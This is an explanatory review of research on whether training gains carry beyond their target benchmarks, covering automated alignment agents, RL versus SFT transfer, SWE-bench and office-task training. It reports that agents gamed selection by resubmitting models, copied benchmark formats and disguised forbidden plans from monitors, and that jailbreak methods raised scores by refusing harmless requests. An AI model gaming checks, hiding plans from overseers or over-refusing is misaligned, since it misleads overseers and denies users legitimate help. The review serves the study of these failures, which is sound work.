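The held-out benchmarks were fairly similar to the target benchmarks, because Chen and colleagues required them to test the same cause of misbehaviour in new material. For example, they regard lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different problems, and would not expect a fix for one to solve the other. The held-out test for power seeking used new games from a benchmark the agents were already optimising. The test for prompt injection was harder, because the model had to resist hidden instructions while using software tools, and the target benchmarks did not involve tool use.

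A second test used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and tries to draw out the bad behaviour over one, three or five turns of conversation. A judge model then rates the worst thing the trained model did, from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the starting models for almost every failure and conversation length. Chen and colleagues had used the held-out benchmarks to choose among the leading methods but never used audit scores for selection, so the audit is the cleaner test.

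The paper gives enough detail on two failures to estimate how much of the gain carried over. On deception, the audit score fell from 7.5 to about 5.7, which is 28% of the distance to a perfect score of 1, while the method closed 82% of the gap on its target benchmarks. On prompt injection, the audit score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the distance, while the method closed 79% of the gap on its targets. Dividing the audit percentage by the benchmark percentage gives a rough equivalent of the transfer ratio, about 0.3 for deception and 1.1 for prompt injection. The audit and the benchmarks use different scales, so only the large difference between the two failures is informative.

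In the same comparison, a method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did as well in the audit as the winner. On prompt injection, the middle method improved by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. The agents may have moved from the middle of the leaderboards to the top by fitting their methods to the benchmarks. The small models may also have had little room left to improve. Chen and colleagues say that four methods per failure are too few to tell.

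### What happened with a single target

The result most relevant to PostTrainBench comes from a side experiment in which agents had to improve a model on only one benchmark. A team working on prompt injection closed 70.9% of the gap on its target benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same trained model's gap widened by 11.9% on one and narrowed by 2.0% on the other, which are −0.17 and 0.03 times the gain on the target.

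Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team with a different target. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the target. Each team's winner was also tested on three refusal benchmarks it had not been trained for, where the average change was at most 0.03 in either direction on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain did not carry over even to these closely related benchmarks, which all test whether a model refuses harmful requests.

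PostTrainBench also gives agents a single score to raise, but part of the gain there comes from the model learning the format, which can carry over to other tasks. The jailbreak result is a better guide to whether further gains carry over once a model has learned the format.

A model could also score well on a single jailbreak benchmark by refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones. On two of the three jailbreak benchmarks, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed about 80% and 95% of the gap, compared with 29% and 43% for methods that did not. Chen and colleagues rejected the methods that refused too much, but an agent guided only by the benchmark score would have preferred them.

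### The cost to other abilities

In the August study, Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on general knowledge (MMLU), arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and following precise instructions (IFEval). Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. Knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight methods and arithmetic scores for seven, though the reward-hacking method lowered arithmetic scores by 10 points. These results are less favourable than the summary of the study, where Anthropic says the agents' fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities.

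These methods passed because the check was lenient. It rejected a model only if the 95% confidence interval around its score lay entirely below the interval around the starting model's score. With 200 IFEval prompts, a model could lose about 11 to 13 points and still pass, whereas an ordinary significance test on the difference would detect a drop of about 9 or 10. Ten falls out of ten are also as unlikely to be chance as the ten held-out improvements.

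Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check of general capability, which uses three tests, can only rule out a collapse. The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* describes the methods in places as preserving general capability, and the later version changes this to "largely preserving". A company that used such a method would get a model that lies less but follows instructions less exactly, and the model might also be worse in ways the three tests would not reveal.

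### The comparison with human researchers

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours per idea to propose a training method under the same rules as the agents. Chen's team implemented the ideas and trained each model with three random seeds.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. On jailbreaks, it closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best human idea. On deception, the agents reached 82%, while the six human ideas averaged 20%. The best human idea was much closer to the agents' result than that average suggests, because Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of it, which implies about 68% for the human idea.

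Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would appear very roughly ten points better than it was, assuming three benchmarks of 200 questions and a starting score of 50%. That is far too little to explain the result on jailbreaks, but it could explain much of the difference on sycophancy, where the agents closed 26% of the gap and the best human idea closed 12%.

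Agents have a practical advantage because they can test hundreds of ideas cheaply and use the feedback. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Starting agents from a human idea did not improve their results. But the comparison with human researchers doesn't show that the agents have better judgement about alignment. One could test this by giving human researchers the same scores and computing time, or by comparing their proposals with the agents' first attempts.

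### The same methods on larger models

Chen and colleagues then ran each chosen method again on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement on the held-out benchmark remained for all ten failures. In four cases, the larger model also came from a different developer. This is better evidence that methods transfer than the April study, because it covers ten methods instead of two.

The experiment put Gemma-2-9B through the same procedure from the beginning, so it transferred the method rather than a trained model. The method could still have produced narrowly specialized models at each size. However, the larger trained models also scored at least as well as their starting versions in the audits, which suggests that it did not.

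The deception method's design helps to explain why it transferred so easily. It needs a model that answers simple factual questions correctly but gives false answers under pressure, and it builds its training data from that model's own answers. A larger Gemma model answers at least as many of these questions correctly, so the method works as long as that model still gives false answers under pressure. The label-correcting method in the April study needed a strong model that makes confident predictions on the examples the weak teacher got wrong, which is less common.

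The largest model in these reruns had 14 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of commercial systems. In the August study, twelve agents spent a week on the larger GLM-4-32B and another twelve on Qwen2.5-72B, trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The average audit score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the first model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the second. The agents searched for new methods directly on these models, so the results show that their skill is useful at that size, but not that a method found on a small model would have worked.

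Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours and over 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 found about 2,400 examples that, when used for training, closed 65% of the gap between the early model's audit score and a perfect one. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. Anthropic calls the dataset roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that procedure has to address far more than ten failures.

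This result does not contradict the failed attempt on Sonnet 4, in which researchers applied a method developed on a small model to a production model. Here, an agent worked on the production model from the start. The agent also used the audit score to choose its data, and Chen and colleagues report no result for the final model on a separate test. The 65% may therefore be partly due to selection and to fitting the audit.

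### Who chose the problems and who scored them

People did much of the preparation for these searches. They chose failures that already had public benchmarks, read samples of the questions and answers to check that each benchmark measured the right thing, and picked models that showed the failure clearly. The agents then tried to raise the benchmark scores. Neither study tests whether an agent could notice a new kind of misbehaviour or decide how to measure it, and Chen and colleagues list failures without benchmarks as a gap in their approach.

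Anthropic also supplied nearly every part of the evaluation. Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code for cheating, invented the audit scenarios and judged the results. In the main audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. If Sonnet 4.6 tends to overlook some form of deception, a model that still deceives in that way will score well. The public benchmarks give some protection, since several use fixed rules instead of a judge. Anthropic has released the code so that others can repeat the work with different judges.

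The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of these became a reported result. In 26 of them, an agent deliberately exploited the selection effect by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher score by chance. In other attempts, agents copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. As in PostTrainBench, the agents often described what they were doing, which made the cheating easier to catch.

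Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automated alignment research will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. When agents optimise for approval, the remaining mistakes are those reviewers are least likely to notice, and models with shared weights and training may all make the same ones. Chen and colleagues reply that they use benchmarks, rather than a person's open-ended judgement, to decide whether a fix works. That answers the objection for mistakes the benchmarks can detect, but they can miss a lot. In the jailbreak experiment, each team's score rose while the model's behaviour on closely related tests hardly changed.

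## Training on one domain or on SWE-bench: gains that largely stayed where they were trained

In the next set of experiments, people rather than agents designed and ran the training. The results are still relevant to trainer agents because the weaker model gets the same kind of update whoever writes the training script. The experiments also included tests outside the training target, which PostTrainBench lacks. Most of the gains did not extend far beyond what the models were trained on, unlike the gains from some training on simulated office work.

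### Mathematics, code and other subjects

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 public RL-trained models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. The RL training covered mathematics, code or both for fourteen models, finance for two, and chat and instruction following for two. Hu's team tested every pair on 16 benchmarks: four in mathematics, seven in code and five in what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables.

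On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the domain a model was trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. But eight of the 18 models got worse in their own domain, and the average gain there comes entirely from two models. Both are versions of Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder, built on Qwen2.5-Coder models that solved 0.5% and 5% of the Python exercises in MBPP before RL, and 77% and 82% after it. Such large increases suggest that the models learned the answer format. Without these two, accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points in the training domain, still less than the 3.7-point fall elsewhere.

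A second experiment is cleaner because only the training data differ. Hu's team took DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already distilled from R1, and trained three copies with RL, each on 40,000 problems from one domain (mathematics, code or general knowledge). The mathematics model gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 on everything else, a transfer ratio of about −0.6. The code model also improved in its own domain and got worse outside it.

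That loss of 1.8 points depends on the averaging method. Hu and colleagues weight each benchmark by its number of questions, so large benchmarks dominate. The mathematics model improved on eight of its 12 off-target benchmarks, including six of the seven for code, and the unweighted average of the 12 changes is a gain of half a point. The published loss comes mainly from the financial benchmark FinBench, where the model's score fell from 52.0% to 44.7%.

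The knowledge model's results show that tasks with the same label can differ. Its training reward rose by 71%, but it did worse on the knowledge benchmarks overall, losing 10.6 points on FinBench. It improved on all four mathematics benchmarks.

### Why similar reasoning might carry a gain across

Hu and colleagues explain these results by the steps that different problems require. On mathematics problems, RL often reinforces planning, working through a chain of exact operations and checking the result. The same habits help with programming puzzles. A legal question may instead require finding the relevant clause in a long document and weighing it against another, and a stronger habit of calculating does little to help with that.

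To measure the similarity, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 problems from the benchmarks, and GPT-4o labelled each step of its reasoning as planning, setting up, executing, verifying and so on. They then compared the mix of steps in each pair of domains using the Jeffreys divergence,

J = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of step type i in the two domains. It is zero when the mixes are identical. It came to 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge, and 0.69 between code and knowledge. Mathematics and code are the closest pair, and models trained on one of them often improved on the other. In the observational study, models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on knowledge.

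The evidence for this explanation is at most suggestive. Three domains give only three distances, and the steps came from Claude rather than the trained models. The measure is also symmetric, so it can't explain why training on knowledge improved mathematics but training on mathematics did not improve knowledge.

The training method may matter as much as the subject. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that models trained with RL only on mathematics generalised well to other domains, whereas models trained with SFT on mathematics did not. A likely reason is that RL reinforces answers the model already gives, while SFT trains it to write like another model. Consistent with this, SFT changed the model's internal representations and word probabilities much more than RL did, especially on requests that needed no reasoning.

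This is a concern for trainer agents because the SFT examples in that study were correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B, much like the data that agents in PostTrainBench often use. If SFT transfers less well than RL, experiments with RL may overstate how well agents' gains transfer.

### What a model can learn from SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests whether an AI agent can fix real software. As *SERA* (2026) describes it, each task comes from a problem report on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent receives the report and the project's code, and must produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. It succeeds if the tests that failed before now pass and no other test breaks. Most researchers use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that, according to *UTBoost* (2025), professional developers checked for clear descriptions and suitable tests.

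The tasks come from only 12 Python projects, and 46% come from one of them, Django, a framework for building websites. A model could raise its score by learning about Django. It could also learn the routine of searching the project, opening the right files, editing them with exactly worded commands and submitting the result. A model that can write good code may still fail at any of these steps. Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025), in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, found that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B submitted no change in 46% of the tasks.

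Developers usually train models for SWE-bench on trajectories, which are complete records of agents solving SWE-bench-style problems. These include every search and edit command, so a model that imitates them learns that sequence of steps along with any programming skill.

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Hybrid-Gym* that the routine accounts for much of the score. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on trajectories from four simpler tasks. Three only required finding the right place in a project and leaving a comment there, and the fourth required writing a missing function. None involved fixing a reported problem, yet the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 25.4 points. Versions of the same model trained on fixing such problems gained 27 to 33 points. Training on the projects that appear in the test did not inflate the gains, so familiarity with Django is probably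 a smaller factor than the routine.

### Seven models on new Django tasks

If training for SWE-bench made a model a better programmer, the model should also do better on other work in Django. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They took 359 methods (functions that belong to a class) from one version of Django and made three tasks from each. The model had to write the method from a description, finish it given the first half, or find and repair it given a broken version and the resulting error messages. Django's own tests decided whether the answer was correct.

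The model received each task as a single prompt, with no scaffold, and had one attempt. Shibaev's team also used 341 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles. The table shows how many percentage points seven public models, all trained to solve SWE-bench problems, gained or lost relative to their starting models.

| Trained model | Starting model | SWE-bench Verified | Write a method | Finish a method | Repair a method | LiveCodeBench |
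|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
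| SWE-agent-LM-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | Qwen3-32B | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Eighteen of the 28 off-target changes are losses. A score on 359 methods has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so many of the small changes could be chance. Still, six of the seven models got better at writing a method, and six got worse at finishing one and at repairing one. The four models based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gained an average of 3.3 points in writing methods, compared with 30.5 on SWE-bench, a transfer ratio of about 0.1. DeepSWE-Preview, which its developers trained with RL, is the only model with more gains than losses. This fits the idea that RL does less damage than SFT, but it is only one model, and it had a different starting point.

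The losses in repair are the most surprising, since SWE-bench tests the ability to fix faults. Formatting explains part of them. Some models wrapped their code in the markup they would use as agents, which the grader couldn't read. SWE-agent-LM-7B did this so often that its score for writing methods fell from 52.9% to 5.9%. But Shibaev and colleagues attribute only 47% of the newly failed answers to format or indentation, and the rest to mistakes in the code.

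It may be unfair to judge an agent without its tools, so Shibaev's team repeated the writing task inside SWE-agent, the scaffold two of the models had been trained to use. With ten steps per task, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 8.6% of the tasks and SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 39.6%. This 31-point gain is nearly as large as the 33-point gain on SWE-bench, even though writing a method from a description is a different task. The model's training did carry over, as long as it could use the same tools.

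However, SWE-agent-LM-32B had learned to work as an agent rather than to write better Django code. With 75 steps, it reached 63.5%, slightly below the 64.1% that the starting model scored when it received the file in a prompt. The training gives a large improvement to a company that plans to use the model inside SWE-agent, but it makes the model slightly worse for code completion in an editor.

Agents trained on SWE-bench don't always improve on other tasks. Zhu and colleagues tested three 7B models trained this way on SWT-Bench, where an agent must write a test that reproduces a reported fault. The models had gained 8.8, 17.2 and 13.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, but their SWT-Bench scores changed by 0.7, 0.0 and −0.7 points. All three scored below 2% on SWT-Bench, so it may have been too hard to reveal a small improvement. However, Zhu and colleagues' own model, trained on a wider range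 of synthetic projects, reached 4.5%.

Shibaev and colleagues also ran a narrower experiment that more closely resembles the work of a trainer agent. They fine-tuned the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on one Django task at a time, using 3,180 methods that did not appear in the test. All six resulting models improved on the task they were trained on, by 5 to 23 points, but 13 of the 18 changes on other tasks were losses. The 32B model trained to finish methods gained 14.5 points on that task and lost 22.8 on repair. The models had mostly learned how to respond to one kind of request, since the three training sets came from the same Django methods and unfamiliar code therefore can't explain the losses.

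### Agents in unfamiliar environments

RL can produce much larger gains when a model acts as an agent, and agent tasks can also differ from one another in more ways. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct in five text-based environments. In WebShop the agent buys a product that matches a description, in SearchQA it answers questions using a search engine, and in TextCraft it crafts items as in Minecraft. ALFWorld simulates household chores, and BabyAI is a grid of rooms and objects.

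Within one environment, gains carried over well from easy tasks to hard ones. When the 7B model was trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. The next table shows how the 7B model's scores changed in other environments, again in points. Each row is a separate training run.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
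| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

The average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 elsewhere, a transfer ratio of 0.08. The ratio for the 3B model was 0.07. But 15 of the 20 changes the table lists for other environments are positive. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, more than it raised the SearchQA score. Both environments depend on searching. In an example Xi's team examined, the starting model typed the whole shopping request into the search box, while the SearchQA-trained model searched for the important details.

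Training on BabyAI gave the worst result, which Xi and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between interfaces (what an agent can observe and the actions it can take). BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues argue that the model came to depend on this list and, without it, failed to produce valid actions in WebShop, where its score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. ALFWorld is also difficult for an agent used to another interface, because it returns the same message for every invalid action, that nothing happens, which gives no hint about what the agent did wrong.

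A missing list of actions probably isn't the whole explanation. The 3B model also trained in BabyAI with the list, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. The 7B model that collapsed in WebShop still improved slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which have no list either. Xi's team based their explanation on reading the agents' actions and did not test it by changing the interface, for example by removing the list from BabyAI during training or adding one to WebShop during the test.

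Surface similarity between environments is also a poor guide to transfer. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that training in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, helped agents on simulated science tasks more than training in the more realistic ALFWorld did. Agents transferred better when their training environment gave them more information to process and required more complex planning. Reasoning step by step during RL also helped them keep their abilities outside the training environment, even when it didn't improve performance within it.

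### Small models, narrow data and short training

All these experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones, and the results, which go up to 32 billion parameters, give little support to the idea that larger models learn more general lessons. In Xi's study, the 7B model gained only a tenth of a point more than the 3B model in unfamiliar environments. In Hu's comparison of model families, the gap between practised and other domains grew with size in some families and shrank in others. Size did help with format in the Django study, where SWE-agent-LM-32B could still answer an ordinary request and its 7B counterpart mostly could not. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters might still transfer better, but that hardly matters for PostTrainBench, whose models have four billion parameters or fewer.

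More training on mathematics did not improve results elsewhere either. Hu and colleagues tested a mathematics model every 100 steps over two passes through the training data. Its gain on mathematics grew from 1.7 to 4.7 points, while its loss elsewhere grew from 0.3 to 1.5. A different RL algorithm gave similar results. Losses elsewhere are not inevitable, since a different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, gained 1.4 points outside mathematics, but that was still much less than the 6.5 points it gained on mathematics.

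The training data were narrow, as they usually are when a trainer agent has one score to raise. Broader data can produce a model that does several things well. When Xi's team trained the 7B model in WebShop and then in TextCraft, it scored 82.5 in TextCraft, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Training in all five environments, either mixed together or one after another, also gave good results in each. But these models had trained in every environment where they did well, so the experiment doesn't show that learning one skill improves another.

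Hu also trained a model on equal parts mathematics, code and knowledge. It improved on code but lost 3.6 points on mathematics. Most of that loss comes from one benchmark, MATH-500. Two of Hu's mathematics models, each trained for one pass through the data, scored 87.1% and 72.6% on that benchmark. Something other than the choice of data must have differed between those two runs, so the mixed-data result deserves little weight.

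Some off-target tests may measure unrelated skills. A model is unlikely to learn about finance from 40,000 mathematics problems, so a failure to improve there is little evidence of whether its reasoning improved. This objection doesn't apply to the Django study, where the language, the codebase and often the goal were the same, or to Chen and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, where all the benchmarks tested the same behaviour.

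The starting models are a better reason to be cautious about applying these results to trainer agents. Most of them could already follow instructions, unlike the base models in PostTrainBench, where learning the answer format could raise many scores at once. The closest case in Hu's data is the 7B Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder, which practised only code and started from a model that could barely complete a coding test. Its score rose from 11% to 80% on GSM8K and from 23% to 76% on checking claims against tables, but its score on LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, fell from 62% to 18%. Across its nine off-target benchmarks, Hu's weighted average is a loss of 23 points, while a plain average is a gain of 14. A model trained by an agent could show the same mixture of large gains and a large loss, and testing it on only one or two other benchmarks could easily miss either.

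## Training on simulated office work: gains that reached other benchmarks

Two companies, Surge AI and Mercor, report that training on long office tasks also improved their models on benchmarks not used in the training. As in the experiments above, people designed the training, but the models were much larger and the tasks longer and more varied. Both companies sell training data, and Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* offers more than 50,000 tasks for licence, so both have a commercial reason to report broad gains. No outside group appears to have replicated either result.

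### How Surge AI trained its model

*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Surge AI trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 office tasks. The tasks fell into 27 categories, such as spreadsheets, calendars, file handling and web browsing, and none involved software engineering. In one of the company's tasks, the model has to compare reports of deliveries, donations and damaged books with a library's catalogue, then list the entries to add or delete. A successful attempt usually takes 30 to 40 turns of tool use. A program then checks the files the model leaves behind against a list of criteria.

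The starting model rarely completed a task even in four attempts, so it would have had few successes to learn from in RL. Mehta's team therefore began with distillation. A stronger model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, attempted the training tasks, and the team used 3,000 of its best attempts for supervised fine-tuning. The team then ran RL on the same 363 tasks using the GSPO algorithm, which compares the rewards of eight attempts at each task.

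The reward was the share of criteria an attempt met, with a minimum for attempts that met fewer than half. If g is that share, the reward for such an attempt was

r = max(g, e), where e = 0.05 × min(tool calls, 6) + 0.05 if the model finished normally + 0.05 if it used more than three different tools.

An attempt that met one criterion in ten, but made six calls with four tools and finished normally, received a reward of 0.40 instead of 0.10. The training therefore rewarded some activity whether or not it helped complete the task, but it also let the model learn from far more tasks. In a trial with four attempts per task, only 16.8% of tasks produced a complete success, but 82.7% produced some reward under this scheme.

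Mehta and colleagues used no tasks or graders from the outside benchmarks in training, and no outside score influenced the reward, the training settings, the choice of final model or the decision to stop. They did consider the leaderboard of one outside benchmark, Toolathlon, when choosing the family of the starting model and the teacher. A teacher that is good at Toolathlon may pass on behavior that suits that benchmark.

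### Five outside benchmarks

Toolathlon (Tool Decathlon) tests whether an agent can complete long jobs across many applications. An agent might have to grade assignments on a teaching platform or synchronise product inventories across databases. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Surge AI paper, says the benchmark has 108 tasks covering 32 applications and 604 tools, with about 20 turns per task.

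Of the other four benchmarks, τ²-Bench simulates customer service, where the agent must look up records and apply company policy. BFCL-V4 is a newer edition of the function-calling test and includes longer exchanges. SWE-Bench Pro tests repairs to real software, and Terminal-Bench 2 tests difficult work on a command line. The table gives the percentage scores before and after training, and the transfer ratio calculated from the gain on Surge AI's 40 held-out tasks.

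| Test | Before | After | Gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | 10.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 | |
| Toolathlon | 22.2 | 31.8 | 9.6 | 0.55 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5 | 26.3 | 5.8 | 0.33 |
| τ²-Bench | 54.8 | 60.1 | 5.3 | 0.30 |
| BFCL-V4 | 55.7 | 59.2 | 3.5 | 0.20 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9 | 47.7 | 2.8 | 0.16 |

(The 17.3 points given earlier for the held-out tasks come from Surge AI's first account of the experiment.)

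The average ratio is 0.31, about four times what Xi and colleagues found for agents trained in a single text-based environment. But the denominator, the gain on the held-out tasks, is uncertain because there were only 40 tasks. The score rose from 10.0% to 27.5%, or from 4 successes to 11. If the two scores have independent errors, the standard error of the gain is about 8.5 points. The Toolathlon ratio would be 1.07 if the true gain were one standard error lower, and 0.37 if it were one standard error higher. An earlier evaluation based on four attempts per task found gains of 21.3 points on the held-out tasks and 10.2 on Toolathlon, a ratio of 0.48.

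Mehta and colleagues ran the full training once and report no confidence intervals for the scores on outside benchmarks. The same rough calculation gives a standard error of about 6 points for the Toolathlon gain, so the 9.6-point gain could still be luck. Terminal-Bench's current version has only 89 tasks, according to Mercor, and a gain of 2.8 points on a test that size is two or three tasks.

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is the best evidence of transfer, because the training included no software engineering and the 5.8-point gain is about 2.6 standard errors on the benchmark's 731 tasks. The gain on Toolathlon is larger relative to its standard error, but Toolathlon is much closer to the training data. Surge AI modelled its collection on Toolathlon and reused some of the benchmark's tool descriptions and some of the software that connects the model to applications.

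The gains on BFCL-V4 came from the parts most like long office work. Scores rose by 5.1 points on agent tasks and 5.0 on multi-turn exchanges, but fell slightly on two other parts, including the one for hallucination. An agent trying to raise a model's score on a single-call benchmark might therefore gain little from this kind of training.

### AC-Small: from law and finance to medicine

Mercor's experiment began with APEX-Agents, its benchmark for the work of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. *APEX-Agents* (2026) describes 160 tasks for each job. Every task takes place in a simulated company, which Mercor calls a world, with documents, spreadsheets, email and chat. A judge model marks the finished work against criteria written by experts.

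In *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (2026), Foody, Vidgen and colleagues report that Applied Compute, a company that trains agents for businesses, created Applied Compute: Small (AC-Small) by post-training the open model GLM-4.7 on almost 2,000 tasks of this kind. Mercor calls the training tasks a development set, but says they share no worlds or prompts with the benchmark. This makes APEX-Agents an in-distribution test, like Surge AI's 40 held-out tasks. AC-Small came fourth on the APEX-Agents leaderboard, where GLM-4.7 was 17th.

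A rise on that leaderboard is weak evidence of improvement at other work, so Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, also tested AC-Small on Toolathlon, APEX and OpenAI's GDPval. APEX covers professional reasoning in consulting, banking, law and primary healthcare. It supplies exactly the files each task needs and requires no tools. GDPval tests finished pieces of work from 44 occupations in nine sectors. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties.

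| Test | GLM-4.7 | AC-Small | Gain | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | 26.5 | 34.6 | 8.0 | 3 runs |
| APEX | 52.5 | 58.2 | 5.7 | 8 runs per task |
| GDPval | 55.0 | 62.7 | 7.7 | 1 run |

GDPval is the closest of the three to real work, but its result is the least certain. If the gain were measured on 200 tasks, for example, it would have a standard error of about 5 points, before counting any disagreement between graders. Robinson does not say who graded AC-Small's work.

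Most surprisingly, AC-Small scored 64.8% on APEX's medical tasks, fourth on the leaderboard, although its training covered only law, consulting and corporate finance. Robinson reports that the APEX gains were mostly in medicine and law, with a smaller change in consulting and a slight decline in finance, within the margin of error. If the model had mainly learned professional facts, it should have improved most in the fields it practised.

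Robinson attributes the medical gain to better working habits. In one task, both models named the right types of test for a patient, but GLM-4.7 left out details such as which veins to scan and the need to take biopsies during a colonoscopy. AC-Small included them and received full marks.

A simpler explanation is that AC-Small writes more. On APEX-Agents, its final answers averaged 1,956 tokens, compared with 631 for GLM-4.7. A longer answer has more chances to meet each marking criterion, even if the model's judgement has not improved. Foody and colleagues reply that the length does not suggest indiscriminate guessing, and that GLM-4.7's average is low partly because it often gave up with a short message that it couldn't find the files. But in September, Mercor (2026) changed the APEX-Agents judge to deny an answer credit on any criterion where it scatters many guesses, but not on the others.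 Marking both models' old answers with a judge of that kind, or limiting their length, would show how much of the gain came from writing more.

The leaderboard comparison also has a problem with scaffolds, which differed between the two models. Mercor tested the original models with ReAct, which it says often improves raw performance, and the trained ones with a simpler loop. That may have put AC-Small at a disadvantage, but scaffolds can raise or lower scores substantially. When Mercor later fixed faults in its scaffold, an untrained Qwen model's average score rose from 22.7% to 28.7%. Scaffolds matter less on APEX, which needs no tools.

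### A repeat with public models

Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) comes closest to a replication. The company worked with the developers of SkyRL, an open-source RL system from Berkeley, to train two Qwen models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, on 1,928 of its tasks. The larger model's score on APEX-Agents rose from 16.1% to 27.3%, and Mercor reports gains of 10 to 12 points for the two models.

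Mercor then tested the same tasks in OpenCode, a different scaffold that provided only code and file tools. Most of the improvement remained, so the models had learned more than how to use the tools they trained with. Both models also improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the tasks and scaffold were new.

This repeat used different starting models and public training software, which makes the February result more credible. But Mercor supplied the data and ran the tests, so the repeat is not independent. Outsiders can now check some of the work because Mercor's public Hugging Face collection includes the two models and records of their attempts, though not AC-Small.

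The two companies' results also agree to some extent. In Surge AI's earlier CoreCraft experiment, GLM-4.6 trained in a simulated computer-parts shop and gained 6.8 points on Toolathlon, averaged over three runs. AC-Small gained 8.0, and the Qwen model in Surge AI's later experiment gained 9.6. Each result could be partly luck, but three similar gains from different models and training data are better evidence than any one alone.

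### Why these gains may have travelled further

Varied training tasks may explain why the gains reached other benchmarks. Surge AI's tasks covered 27 categories, which gave its model fewer chances to succeed by learning one routine. Extra passes over the same 363 tasks did not help, and performance eventually fell. Mehta and colleagues therefore suggested that more varied tasks would be more useful than more training.

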